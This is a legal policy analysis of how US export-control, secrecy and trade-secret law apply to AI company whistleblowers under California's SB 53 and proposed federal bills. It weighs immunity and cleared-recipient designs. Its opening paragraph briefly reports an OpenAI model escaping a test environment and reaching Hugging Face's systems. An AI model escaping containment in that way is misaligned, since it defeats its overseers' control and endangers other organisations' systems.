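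Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that on 23 July members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the Great American AI Act draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. He also wanted new language on containing AI systems, after an OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The audit and transparency requirements come from parts of the draft other than section 113, which may have been dropped when the draft was split up.

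## The view that most confidential reports to government break no rule

The lawful-act limit in the federal proposals matters only if a disclosure is unlawful, and there is a good case that few disclosures to American officials would be. Export law restricts who may receive technology and where it may go, but it doesn't stop people in the United States from showing controlled technology to one another if none of them is a foreign person. An employee in San Francisco who hands a controlled file to a US citizen in the California Attorney General's office has normally exported nothing, so there is no export violation for a whistleblower law to excuse.

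This argument is largely right about export law, but it fails for classified information and Restricted Data, which even US citizens need federal authorization to receive. It also depends on the employee knowing who will read her report, which SB 53's reporting channels can make difficult.

### Transfers between people in the United States

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR. Section 734.13, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* as it stood in August 2026, defines an export of technology as sending it out of the country or releasing it to a foreign person inside the country. Under section 734.15, technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone exchanges it with a foreign person orally or in writing. A phone call or a glance at a screen can therefore be a release,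 but only if a foreign person hears the call or sees the screen.

Under section 734.18(a)(2), transferring technology or software from one person in the United States to another is not an export if the recipient is not a foreign person. An individual employee can rely on this provision as easily as a company can, because it sets no conditions on the sender's job or motive and does not require the company's consent. The sender can also be a foreign person. For example, an Indian engineer on a work visa who already has lawful access to a file could give it to an American official without a licence.

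The ITAR contain the same rule for military technical data in section 120.54, *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*. Their definitions of "export" and "release", in sections 120.50 and 120.56, mostly follow those in Commerce's EAR, but the ITAR are stricter about nationality. The EAR treat a release to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, while the ITAR treat it as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or is now a permanent resident.

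The ITAR also define "U.S. person" to include any federal, state or local government body, according to the legal database Lexaris's copy of the rules. The California Attorney General's office is therefore a U.S. person. This only partly helps the employee, because a foreign lawyer who works there is still a foreign person, and showing him the data is still an export.

Much of what a whistleblower would want to send is not controlled technology. BIS distinguishes between being subject to the EAR and needing a licence. Technology that is subject to the EAR but not on Commerce's control list usually needs a licence only for certain destinations, recipients or uses. Information that doesn't meet the definition of technology is generally outside the EAR. Minutes of the meeting at which managers decided to release a model, or emails in which a tester is told to drop a concern, may be the best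 evidence of wrongdoing, but they would rarely help anyone develop or produce a listed item.

If the file does contain technical detail, the employee may not be able to tell whether it is controlled. She can ask the State Department to rule on whether the technology is on its munitions list, and she doesn't have to register as an exporter first. According to the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), the department gives a preliminary response within ten working days of a complete request, and an applicant who has no final answer after 45 days may ask it to speed up. That is slow for an employee worried about a model due for release next week. In most cases, though, she doesn't need a ruling. If the recipient is a US person in the United States, and the file stays in the country, the transfer is not an export even if the technology is controlled.

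### Government exemptions from the export rules

A federal official may be a foreign person or working abroad, for example at an embassy. Giving controlled technology to such an official is an export, so the employee needs a licence or an exemption.

License Exception GOV, in section 740.11 of the EAR, is fairly generous. The June 2026 text, in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, covers items "made by or consigned to" a US government department or agency solely for its official use. An employee can consign an item to an agency, and investigating a reported danger would presumably be official use. This part of the exception does not require a contract or a prior request from the agency, although some neighbouring parts do. So an individual employee can probably use it for an unsolicited report, subject to the general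 restrictions on all licence exceptions.

The exception does not apply when an agency merely passes something on for a private person, so a whistleblower could not use it to send material through the FBI to a researcher in London. Contractors who support an agency qualify only if they work in a government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision. The definition of an agency includes the government's "branches", which might cover Congress, though the wording is unclear. It does not cover state governments.

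Another part of section 740.11 permits some exports to agencies of cooperating foreign governments for official use in their own territory, though it excludes many sensitive items, including those controlled for nuclear non-proliferation. An employee might be able to use this licence exception to send some controlled technology to a British government agency, but the exception would not let her show the same technology to a foreign lawyer working for California. SB 53 would not protect the report to the British agency, because its list of recipients does not include foreign governments.

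The ITAR exemption is much harder for a whistleblower to use. Section 126.4, in eCFR's *Transfers by or for the United States Government*, lets a private person transfer technical data to a federal agency without a licence only "at its request", so an unsolicited report does not qualify. She could send a warning without the data and wait for the agency to ask for the rest, but that would take time and depend on an official taking her seriously. A separate exemption, in section 125.4, also requires a request, in this case an official written one from the Defense Department.

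ITAR exemptions also involve paperwork designed for exporters. According to the Federal Register text, anyone using one must record what was sent, to whom, for what purpose and how, along with the name of the person responsible. For technical data, the sender must also certify in writing which exemption applies and keep the certificate for five years. People who have to register with the State Department must do so before using an exemption. Registration is for those in the business of exporting defence articles, and the rules treat one export as enough to be in that business, though the description hardly fits someone making a single report. A company's export office could manage all this, but an employee acting alone, and perhaps anonymously, would find it daunting.

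These difficulties arise only when the recipient is abroad or is a foreign person. A whistleblower who reports to a US citizen at a federal agency in Washington needs no exemption under either set of rules.

### Warnings without technical detail

Many reports don't need to contain anything sensitive. An employee can write that a model gave expert-level help with a pathogen in a test on a certain date, that two named managers saw the result, and that the records are in a particular folder. An official who reads this knows what the danger is, whom to question and what to demand, but nothing in the report would help anyone make a weapon. The California Attorney General can then subpoena the records, and the company's lawyers have to work out how to hand them over lawfully.

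Anthropic and OpenAI warned the public about cryptography in December 2026 without revealing their methods, but they were powerful companies whose claims people had reason to believe. Officials could more easily dismiss an unknown employee who gave as little detail.

She also needs a recipient who can act on the warning. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the California Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. It also argues that the state agencies need access to specialised expertise. An office without it may not know what to ask for, so the employee has a reason to attach the proof after all.

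Under export law, a whistleblower can safely tell officials which folder holds the evidence, but giving them her password is riskier. Section 734.19 of the EAR requires the same authorization for passwords and other "access information" as for the technology itself, if the sender knows that sharing them would lead to an unauthorized release. The ITAR have a similar rule. Sending the password to a US citizen in Sacramento would not be an export, but it might well breach computer misuse law, and it would let anyone who later obtained the message open the files.

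In some cases, even a warning without technical details is sensitive. If a government customer tested the model in a classified programme, the result may be classified, and perhaps the test's existence is too. If the warning concerns broken cryptography, naming the system shows attackers where to look. The practical argument works best for a company's own private research, especially on biological and chemical risks, where the conclusion is usually far less sensitive than the method.

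### Classified information and Restricted Data

The recipient-based argument does not apply to federal secrets. Under section 4.1 of Executive Order 13526, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need the information for a lawful government function. US citizenship meets none of these conditions. A transfer of classified military data between two Americans in Los Angeles can therefore be a crime under the Espionage Act even if it is not an export under the ITAR.

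A state attorney general's office is not an authorized recipient of classified information by default. Under a 2010 executive order, federal agencies can grant clearances to state officials, and some people in the California Department of Justice may hold them for work on terrorism or organised crime. But a clearance for that work does not give them a need to know about an AI company's classified contract. The employee would also have no easy way to find out who holds a clearance.

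Access to Restricted Data requires its own authorization under the Atomic Energy Act. The Act generally requires a background investigation first, and the usual Energy Department clearance for nuclear weapon design is a Q clearance. SB 53 does not give state staff this authorization, and a state legislature could not do so. License Exception GOV would not help with a report to a federal agency either, because it only removes an EAR licence requirement and does not authorize anyone to receive nuclear secrets.

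For these two kinds of information, the claim that most reports break no rule holds only for reports that omit the secret. An employee who has to include the secret needs a recipient who is authorized to receive it and a secure way to send it.

### Email, cloud storage and encryption

Even a report between two US citizens can leave the country. An email service may keep copies in Ireland, or an official may open the file on a trip to Canada. Sending technology out of the United States is an export even if no foreigner reads it, so the method of delivery can make an otherwise lawful transfer unlawful.

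Both sets of export rules have an encryption carve-out that deals with much of this problem. Under section 734.18(a)(5) of the EAR, sending or storing technology abroad is not an export if the sender meets four conditions:

- the technology is unclassified;
- it is encrypted end to end, so that it stays unreadable between the sender and the intended recipient and no third party holds the means to decrypt it;
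- the encryption meets a federal standard known as FIPS 140-2, or is at least as effective;
- the sender does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

BIS adds that data passing through a country over the internet does not count as stored there. The ITAR version is similar, but it also bars sending the data from an embargoed country or intentionally to a person in one. It requires the intended recipient to be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone authorized to receive the data.

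Ordinary email generally falls outside the carve-out. Most providers encrypt messages between servers but can usually read them, which makes the provider a third party with the means to decrypt. It is less clear whether an unprotected email between two Americans becomes an export because it briefly passes through a foreign server. In the Federal Register (2019), the State Department explained that transmitting or storing properly secured data through foreign infrastructure is not an export, which leaves open whether sending unsecured data the same way is one. Prosecutors would struggle to show that an employee who knew nothing about her email provider's servers had broken the law wilfully, though a civil penalty would not require such proof.

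She can avoid most of this risk by encrypting the file herself and giving the official the password separately, or by delivering it on a drive in person. Neither method makes it lawful to send classified information or Restricted Data, because the carve-outs cover only unclassified data and the recipient would still need authorization. The ban on disclosing Restricted Data applies whether or not there was an export. It would therefore not help to argue that a nuclear weapon design is technically unclassified under the ITAR because it is secret by statute and the ITAR define "classified" by reference to Executive Order 13526.

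### SB 53's internal channel

An internal report can break export law even though the information stays within a company that already has it, because the law restricts which people may receive technology. A company may lawfully hold a file that its foreign staff or directors are not entitled to read.

For large developers, the difficulty is SB 53's quarterly sharing of reports with officers and directors. LawAI considers this sharing one of the channel's main strengths because it tells the board what worries employees and lets it check how managers are responding. But it can also regularly send controlled technology to people the employee did not choose. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that even a director visiting the United States on business can be a foreign person. Sending the papers to an American director in London can also be a problem, because that is an export whatever his nationality.

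To comply with both laws, the company could apply for a licence, give the full file only to directors who are US persons in the United States, or give the whole board a summary that describes the danger without the technical detail. The statute does not expressly permit the summary, though it is the obvious choice. When the Legislature required developers to publish safety documents, it let them redact material to protect national security or comply with federal law. It included no such provision for the quarterly reports that companies must share.

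A court would probably let a company give its directors a sensible summary. Section 5 of SB 53 states that its duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other laws, and quarterly sharing is meant to inform directors about dangers, which rarely requires showing them a protocol or a design. But the company would be relying on the court's good sense, and a cautious general counsel might prefer to tell employees not to upload any technical evidence. That would reduce the export risk but make the channel less useful for the most serious reports.

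The first person to read the report could also be a foreign person, whether that reader is a compliance officer, an outside company running the reporting software or a safety researcher assigned to check the claim. SB 53 protects reports to managers and investigating colleagues whatever their nationality. But if an employee gives controlled technology directly to a manager she knows to be a foreign person, and nobody has the required licence, she makes the unlawful release herself.

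### What the state may do with a report

State officials may share a report made to the California Attorney General with the Legislature and with other state and federal bodies. They must "strongly consider" national security and certain other risks when they do so, but they may still send the report after considering those risks. The provision does not require them to check whether a recipient is a foreign person or has a security clearance.

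The California Legislature set firmer limits on disclosure elsewhere in the same law. The Attorney General's annual summary of whistleblower reports, due from January 2027, must leave out anything that would compromise national security or that federal law prohibits disclosing. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to reports about companies' internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know. Neither rule applies when the Attorney General passes on an employee's report. That report is exempt from the public records law, which keeps it from journalists but does not prevent it from reaching a foreign policy adviser in the Legislature.

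The telephone hotline may spread a report even more widely. SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says the office must refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority. Officials must keep the caller's information confidential during the initial review, but the committee's account mentions no such duty afterwards. If an employee describes a controlled technique over the phone, her description could reach an agency she did not contact.

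If the state gave the technology to a foreign person, the state would be mainly responsible. The ITAR definition of "person" includes government bodies, so a state office that shows technical data to a foreign employee makes the export itself. A whistleblower's transfer to a US citizen does not become an export just because the recipient later passes the file on. But section 734.15(b) of the EAR requires authorization for "any act causing" a release, which could cover a whistleblower who knew that the lawyer she sent the file to would immediately give it to a foreign colleague. If she had no reason to expect that, her connection to the release seems too remote for a wilful offence, and probably for a civil penalty too.

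Under these provisions, state officials could still handle reports carefully by marking files as export-controlled, limiting access to US persons and sending anything sensitive straight to a federal agency. SB 53 permits these steps but doesn't require them, and the employee has no right to be told where her report went.

### The employee's own lawyer

A careful employee would see a lawyer before reporting anything. The lawyer may be the first outsider to learn about the danger, and the export and secrecy rules apply to that meeting too.

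Export law treats a whistleblower's lawyer like anyone else. If the lawyer is a US person in the United States, the whistleblower can hand over a controlled file without exporting it. If the lawyer is a foreign person, the whistleblower needs a licence, because attorney-client privilege keeps a conversation from being used as evidence but does not authorize an export. California does not require lawyers to be citizens or lawful residents. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court admitted Sergio Garcia to the bar although he had no legal immigration status. The same export rules apply to sharing the file with the lawyer's paralegals, translators and document-storage company.

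An employee's lawyer, like any other recipient, needs authorization to receive classified information or Restricted Data, and being hired does not provide it. The leading example involved Danny Stillman, a former employee of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who sued when the government refused to clear parts of his book about China's nuclear weapons programme. The trial judge ordered the government to let Stillman's lawyer see the disputed passages. In *Stillman v. CIA* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that order, holding that the judge should first have tried to decide, without the lawyer's help, whether the passages were properly classified. Given the court's reluctance to let a lawyer read secrets his client already knew, an employee can hardly assume that she may share classified information at a first consultation.

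SB 53 and the federal bill also leave a gap in protection against the employer, because neither includes the employee's lawyer in its list of recipients. A company might argue that an employee breached her confidentiality agreement by showing a lawyer its files, even if the transfer was lawful. California case law offers her some support. In *Fox Searchlight Pictures v. Paladino* (2001), a state appeals court held that a company's former in-house lawyer could tell her own lawyers confidential facts relevant to her wrongful dismissal claim. But that case concerned a film studio's confidential information, and it doesn't authorize anyone to see federal secrets.

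A whistleblower's lawyer rarely needs the sensitive material at the start. The whistleblower can say that she has a document about a weapon, where it came from and whom she wants to tell. That is enough for the lawyer to advise her on how to report it and, if necessary, to find a colleague with a security clearance.

### The five test cases under present law

The table applies these rules to the five hypothetical reports. It covers only whether each transfer is lawful on its face, not whether the employer could punish the employee for making it.

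| Test case | Regime | Is the transfer lawful? | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning without controlled detail, to the California Attorney General | None of the export or secrecy rules | Yes | The letter contains no controlled technology or federal secrets |
| 2. Export-controlled technology, to a US-citizen lawyer in the Attorney General's office | EAR | Yes | The lawyer is a US citizen in California, and the file stays in the country or travels under the encryption carve-out |
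| 3. The same technology, through the internal channel, to a foreign director | EAR | The upload is lawful if only US persons in the United States can open it; the release to the director is not | The director receives the technology itself, without a licence |
| 4. Restricted Data, to the California Attorney General | Atomic Energy Act | No | The lawyer has no federal authority to receive it |
| 5. Restricted Data, to the Energy Department's inspector general | Atomic Energy Act | Only if the recipient and the system both have the right authorization | Who opens the message, and how she sent it |

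The second case is the best evidence that the conflict is small, because the report is lawful even though it gives weapons-related technology to a state office. It would be unlawful if the lawyer were a foreign person, and License Exception GOV would not make it lawful, because California is not an agency of the US government.

In the third case, the company commits the clearer violation, since it chooses what its directors see. If the employee believes that the company will remove technical detail before the board sees her report, she has not wilfully caused an unlicensed release. If she knows that a director is a foreign person and that the company forwards every attachment unread, she runs a real risk of violating section 734.15(b). Few employees would know both facts, and it is awkward to ask when the channel is anonymous.

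The fourth case is hard to defend. Section 2277 appears to cover the employee, and her guilt would depend on what she knew or had reason to believe. She might say she did not realise that a design from a private company's model could be a government secret. That claim would be more convincing from a general software engineer than from someone whose job is to test models for nuclear weapons knowledge. If she left the design out of her report and described only what the model had done, the report would resemble the first case, unless the description revealed part of the design.

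In the fifth case, the same requirement of knowledge helps the employee. She is writing to the inspector general of the department that runs the nuclear weapons programme, and she has good reason to think that the office can receive nuclear secrets. If an uncleared assistant opens the message and the employee had no reason to expect that, she has not committed the offence in section 2277. Ordinary email would weaken her position, because many people without authorization could have access to the message in transit, and someone who knows that the file contains a weapon design can be expected to know that too. She would do better to telephone first and ask how to deliver the file, without describing the design.

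## The case for immunity on the model of the Defend Trade Secrets Act

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would stop the government from punishing an employee whose report breaks export or secrecy law. Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which let companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets but gave immunity to whistleblowers who disclose a trade secret confidentially to an official or a lawyer. That immunity does not cover violations of export or secrecy law. There is a reasonable case for extending it to export-controlled technology, but a much weaker one for classified information and Restricted Data.

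### What section 1833(b) covers

The immunity is in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), and the Congressional Record's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2015* (2016) gives the text as the Senate passed it. It frees an individual from criminal and civil liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law" for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official or to an attorney. The individual must act "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Disclosure to an official may be indirect, for example through a lawyer who passes the documents to an agency.

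The official who receives a report does not need authority over the suspected violation, so a county prosecutor qualifies just as the Justice Department does. Congress dropped that requirement in 2016. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the earlier exception covered only reports to a government body with lawful authority over the suspected violation.

The immunity also covers trade secrets in court documents filed under seal. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case if she files any document containing it under seal and otherwise discloses it only under a court order.

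Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract that governs an employee's use of confidential information, though the contract can instead refer to a policy document on reporting suspected violations. "Employee" includes contractors and consultants. An employer that doesn't notify an employee can still sue that employee, but can't recover legal fees or exemplary damages (up to twice the ordinary damages).

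Section 1833(b) blocks trade secret suits and prosecutions for trade secret theft, but unlike SB 53 it does not protect anyone from dismissal, so an employee of an AI company may need both laws. In the second test case, the model outputs that the employee sends to the Attorney General's office are probably the company's trade secrets as well as export-controlled technology. If she is reporting a suspected violation of law, section 1833(b) should defeat a trade secret claim over the outputs.

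### Menell's proposal and the sponsors' reasons

The idea came from Peter Menell, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (2016), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he wrote that companies were increasingly suing whistleblowers and their lawyers for breaching non-disclosure agreements. Courts recognized a limited privilege to disclose trade secrets in the public interest, but it depended on the kind of information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person had obtained the secret. An employee could not know in advance whether the privilege would protect her, and most had never heard of it.

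Menell proposed to protect disclosures to "trusted intermediaries" who already have a duty to keep secrets, such as federal officials, who can be punished for revealing trade secrets without authority, and lawyers, who must protect their clients' confidences. The government would learn about the suspected crime without the secrets reaching the company's competitors. Menell (2017) recounts in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* that an early draft of the article reached congressional staff and that the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity provision implements its proposals.

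Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley offered the whistleblower provision as an amendment in January 2016, and the Judiciary Committee accepted it without objection. *Statement of Senator Patrick Leahy* (2016) names two watchdog groups that supported it, the Government Accountability Project and the Project on Government Oversight. *"Defend Trade Secrets Act" Signed into Law* (Whistleblowers Blog, 2016) reports that a third, the National Whistleblower Center, had told the committee that whistleblowers were facing threats of counterclaims. Grassley argued on the Senate floor that the provision would help the people best placed to report illegal conduct to come forward. The Senate passed the Act 87 to 0. *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers* (Freedom to Tinker, 2016), though written by an active opponent of the Act, calls the provision narrow but potentially useful.

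Senator Chris Coons, who wrote the Act with Senator Orrin Hatch, is now a co-sponsor of Senator Grassley's AI whistleblower bill. Coons and Grassley therefore knew how Congress writes an immunity when they introduced a bill without one, so a court would have good reason not to read one into it.

### How courts have applied the immunity

Menell expected the immunity to spare whistleblowers the cost of a lawsuit. Courts have instead treated it as a defence that the employee must establish, and employees have succeeded early in a case only when the court record already showed why they disclosed the documents.

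The first reported decision on the Act's immunity was *Unum Group v. Loftus*, in Massachusetts in December 2016. Timothy Loftus was a director at the insurer Unum, whose lawyers had interviewed him for an internal investigation of its claims practices. Security cameras then recorded him leaving the building with boxes and bags of documents. He gave the documents to his own lawyer and refused to return them. Unum sued him for misappropriating trade secrets and for conversion, which means wrongly taking or keeping someone else's property.

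Loftus asked the judge to dismiss the trade secret claims because of the immunity, and the judge refused. *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016) explains that the judge held the immunity to be an affirmative defence. Such a defence can end a case before the parties exchange evidence in discovery only if the complaint and a few other permitted sources prove it "with certitude". Nobody had yet established which documents Loftus took, whether his lawyer had all of them or whether Loftus had other plans for them. The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to return the documents and destroy their copies. He based that order on the conversion claim alone, so winning on immunity would not necessarily have let Loftus keep the documents. The Massachusetts District Court (2016) docket shows that the case ended less than three months later.

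Menell attacked the decision in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017). He compared the provision to the immunity of police officers, which the Supreme Court has described as protection from the suit itself, not only from liability. If an employee swears that he gave documents only to a lawyer or an official, for the permitted purpose, Menell would require the employer to produce concrete evidence to the contrary. Otherwise any company could force a whistleblower through a lawsuit by questioning his motives. This is a good argument about the provision's purpose, but the text gives it less support. The word "solely" makes the employee's purpose a question of fact, and Congress did not say who must prove it.

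Mintz's *District Court Grants Protection under DTSA Whistleblower Immunity for First Time* (2018) describes *Christian v. Lannett*, a 2018 decision that was apparently the first in which an employee won on the immunity. A former employee who was suing for discrimination had given company documents to her lawyer, and the company responded with a trade secret claim against her. The Pennsylvania court dismissed that claim. Foley's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* points out that the court counted discrimination as a suspected violation of law, so the immunity is not limited to fraud. But she had disclosed the documents to meet her discovery obligations in a pending case, which left little doubt about her purpose.

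Which party sues first also matters. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) observes that because Unum sued first, its own allegations limited what the judge could consider. Troutman's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* advises companies to sue first for this reason.

The decision most favourable to employees is *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for a consulting firm that checked internal controls at FirstEnergy, an energy company involved in a corruption scandal. The two companies alleged that he downloaded 57 confidential files after the firm dismissed him. His lawyer gave the files to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

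The judge agreed that immunity was an affirmative defence but still dismissed the trade secret claims. The companies had attached to their complaint a letter in which Pircio's lawyer said that Pircio had shared the documents only with him and, through him, with government officials. The companies speculated that discovery might reveal another purpose, but the judge did not think that was enough to sustain the claims. Pircio's motives, even if mixed, did not matter because the companies had not alleged any wider disclosure. The judge also refused to let them sue under trade secret law over how Pircio had acquired the files, because a whistleblower might then be immune for handing over a document but liable for obtaining it.

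In the same opinion, the judge distinguished two cases in which courts had let trade secret claims proceed. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), a federal court in California could not tell from the pleadings whether an employee had complained to a state agency in confidence. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020), a Pennsylvania court could not tell whether the employee had given the documents to a lawyer. Pircio won early largely because his opponents had put his lawyer's letter before the court. A more careful company would leave such a letter out.

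### Why the immunity does not cover export and secrecy offences

Section 1833(b) removes liability only under trade secret law. The EAR, the ITAR, the Espionage Act and the Atomic Energy Act are not trade secret laws, so a disclosure that is immune from a trade secret suit can still be a federal crime. All four apply whether or not the information has commercial value.

Congress confirmed in section 1833(b)(5) that the immunity is limited to trade secret law. Except as expressly provided, nothing in the immunity authorizes, or limits liability for, "an act that is otherwise prohibited by law." An employee might argue that this refers to how she obtained the material, because the only example in the text is unlawful access. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016) report uses the same example. But it is only an example, and the immunity would be limited to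 trade secret law even without (b)(5). In *FirstEnergy*, the judge took (b)(5) to mean that companies could still sue under the federal computer fraud statute, although the claim failed because courts in that region confine the statute to hacking. By the same reasoning, prosecutors can still bring export or secrecy charges.

The immunity also requires a suspected violation of law, and many AI dangers involve no violation. SB 53 narrows this gap a little, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee therefore meets this requirement if she thinks her company is ignoring its framework, but probably not if she thinks it is following one that is far too weak, however dangerous the model is.

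Finally, the immunity covers disclosures to officials and lawyers, not to managers or directors. It was never meant for internal channels, so copying it into export law would not help with the foreign director in the third test case.

### The argument for a wider immunity

Advocates for AI whistleblowers have focused on employers. In their July 2026 recommendations on the federal bill, Gitau and colleagues propose making retaliation against whistleblowers a crime, but they do not ask for whistleblowers to be immune from prosecution. Their proposed protection for public disclosures also excludes classified information. The case for a wider immunity therefore rests mainly on extending Menell's reasoning to kinds of secrets he did not write about.

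His main concern was certainty. An AI employee who wants to send technical evidence to an official may have to work out whether the evidence is controlled, whether the official is a foreign person and whether her email will leave the country. With an immunity like section 1833(b), she would need to know only that she was giving the evidence to an official or a lawyer, in confidence and for the purpose of reporting wrongdoing.

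An immunity for confidential reports would help most where the law gives little weight to good intentions. *National security information disclosures and the role of intent* (Papandrea, 2015) describes this feature of the Espionage Act and some later secrecy statutes. *The Public Interest Defense* (Thoelecke, 2026) proposes a narrow public interest defence for whistleblowers who disclose government wrongdoing responsibly, including through the press. The immunity would be a more modest change. It would not protect leaks to the press, and the employee would not have to persuade a jury that her disclosure had served the public.

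A federal immunity would also bind prosecutors. Only Congress can excuse someone from a federal offence, so California could not provide this protection by amending SB 53. In some ways Congress would be doing less than it did in 2016, because an immunity from export or secrecy charges would mostly limit its own statutes. The Congressional Budget Office noted in 2016 that the trade secret immunity would override state laws on individual liability.

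Supporters can also argue that allowing confidential disclosure is safer than requiring silence. An employee who has no safe way to show officials her evidence may give up or take it to a journalist. If she can show it to a few people who must keep it secret, the government learns about the danger without the method becoming public.

The trade secret cases suggest that copying section 1833(b) word for word would not give an employee much certainty. In a prosecution the government always files first, and an indictment is unlikely to include a letter that proves the defence. Judges in criminal cases also generally leave disputed facts about the alleged offence for trial. An employee with a valid immunity could still have to convince a jury that reporting was her only purpose. To prevent this, Congress would have to require the government to disprove the immunity and let judges decide the issue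 early.

Congress would also have to replace "suspected violation of law" with wording that covers dangers that break no law. It could use "substantial and specific danger". Gitau and colleagues note that courts have interpreted this phrase for three decades under the federal employees' whistleblower statute. Whether a model poses such a danger is often a matter of expert judgement, so the immunity would need to protect an employee whose belief was reasonable but wrong.

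### Objections based on the kind of secret

The most serious objection is that the harm from a leak is different. If an official leaks a trade secret, the company loses money, and a court can award damages or a reasonable royalty. A court has no comparable remedy once a nuclear weapon design has reached a foreign government or a terrorist group, and the loss falls on the public, which did not agree to the risk.

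Supporters can reply that the model may be the bigger leak. If it gives the design to paying customers, one more copy in a state lawyer's office adds little danger and might get the model withdrawn. This is persuasive if officials will not act without the design. But the employee can usually send a warning without it. Immunity then only lets her make her report more credible by including the design, and for nuclear secrets that doesn't seem worth the risk.

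Storage is another problem. Section 1833(b) covers disclosures to local as well as federal officials, and "in confidence" refers to a duty of secrecy, not to the security of the recipient's computers. A county prosecutor's office ordinarily has no reason to have the approved storage and networks that federal rules require for classified information and Restricted Data. Menell's argument that officials can keep secrets relied on the sanctions that federal employees face, but those sanctions don't bind state officials or stop hackers.

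The person who receives a whistleblower's report may also need protection. Section 793(e) of the Espionage Act makes it an offence for someone who has defence documents without authorization to willfully keep them instead of delivering them to a federal officer entitled to receive them. A state lawyer who received such documents would have to hand them over and could not use them in an investigation. Congress did not face this problem in 2016, because officials may lawfully receive trade secrets. Congress could limit the new immunity to reports made to officials with the right clearance, but that would closely resemble the rival solution of special channels for secret material.

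An employee may also misjudge what she is sending. Section 1833(b) does not require her to send only what is relevant. Menell considered this a strength because people without legal training can't easily judge relevance. It worries employers, and Taylor and Stein (2019), in *How Safe Is That Harbor?*, ask companies to imagine an employee who carries out duffle bags of documents the day after an internal investigation begins. If the documents are ordinary business records and the lawyer keeps them safe, taking too many may do little harm. But an employee of an AI company who downloads thousands of model outputs could include a weapon design she hasn't read.

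Congress could protect only disclosures that were reasonably necessary to the report. That would discourage wholesale copying, but it would also restore the uncertainty Menell wanted to remove, because a court would decide afterwards what had been necessary. Supporters might answer that employees already have to make hard judgements about sensitive files, and that immunity for disclosures to lawyers would let them get help. That argument works for commercial secrets and export-controlled files, but is less convincing for classified information, which most lawyers have no authority to see and no approved place to keep.

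The objection that a spy could use the immunity as cover is weaker, because a report to an official would not excuse a separate disclosure to a foreign government. The *FirstEnergy* opinion describes a Utah case, *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, in which the court treated disclosures to a lawyer and the Justice Department as protected but let claims continue over the use of the same material to compete with its owner.

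### An immunity for export-controlled technology alone

Most of these objections concern classified information and Restricted Data, so Congress could exclude both from the immunity. The narrower immunity would protect an individual who gives unclassified export-controlled technology, in confidence, to a federal or state official or a lawyer in the United States in order to report a violation or a serious danger.

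Immunity would change the result in fairly few cases, mainly those in which the lawyer in the Attorney General's office, or the employee's own lawyer, was a foreign person. It would protect the employee from a civil penalty if she had made an honest mistake about the lawyer's nationality, and from prosecution if she had known the lawyer was a foreign person.

Critics could object that export-controlled technology is sometimes at least as dangerous as classified information. A private company's model might write a method for making a pathogen more transmissible, which could kill far more people than many classified documents could. The EAR might be the only federal rules on who may receive that method. But they already allow the employee to give it to any US citizen in the country, with no security clearance or secure storage. The immunity would add a few foreign officials and lawyers with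 duties of confidentiality, so the extra risk seems small.

Section 1833(b) protects only individuals, so if Congress copied its wording, Commerce might still fine the company for its employee's release. The company would then have a reason to keep technical evidence away from staff who might report it, unless Congress protected the company too. The employee would also have to know that her file contained no Restricted Data, and an engineer with no nuclear training might not be able to tell. She would have little certainty if she lost immunity whenever she was wrong, but covering every honest mistake would sometimes protect the release of a nuclear secret.

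## The case for sending protected reports only to cleared recipients

An immunity would excuse an employee for giving a secret to someone who may have no way of protecting it. Congress could instead protect reports containing classified information or Restricted Data only when they go to cleared recipients, meaning officials who hold the right security clearance and need to know the information. The warning would then reach someone who can act on it, without exposing the secret to anyone unauthorized to have it.

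The best argument for this design is that the employee commits no crime. Under section 793 of the Espionage Act and section 2277 of the Atomic Energy Act, the offences a whistleblower is most likely to commit depend on the recipient having no right to the information. If she delivers a nuclear weapon design securely to an official with authority to receive it, there is no offence for Congress to excuse. Her disclosure also satisfies the lawful-act limit in the federal proposals, and her employer can't claim that federal security rules required it to discipline her.

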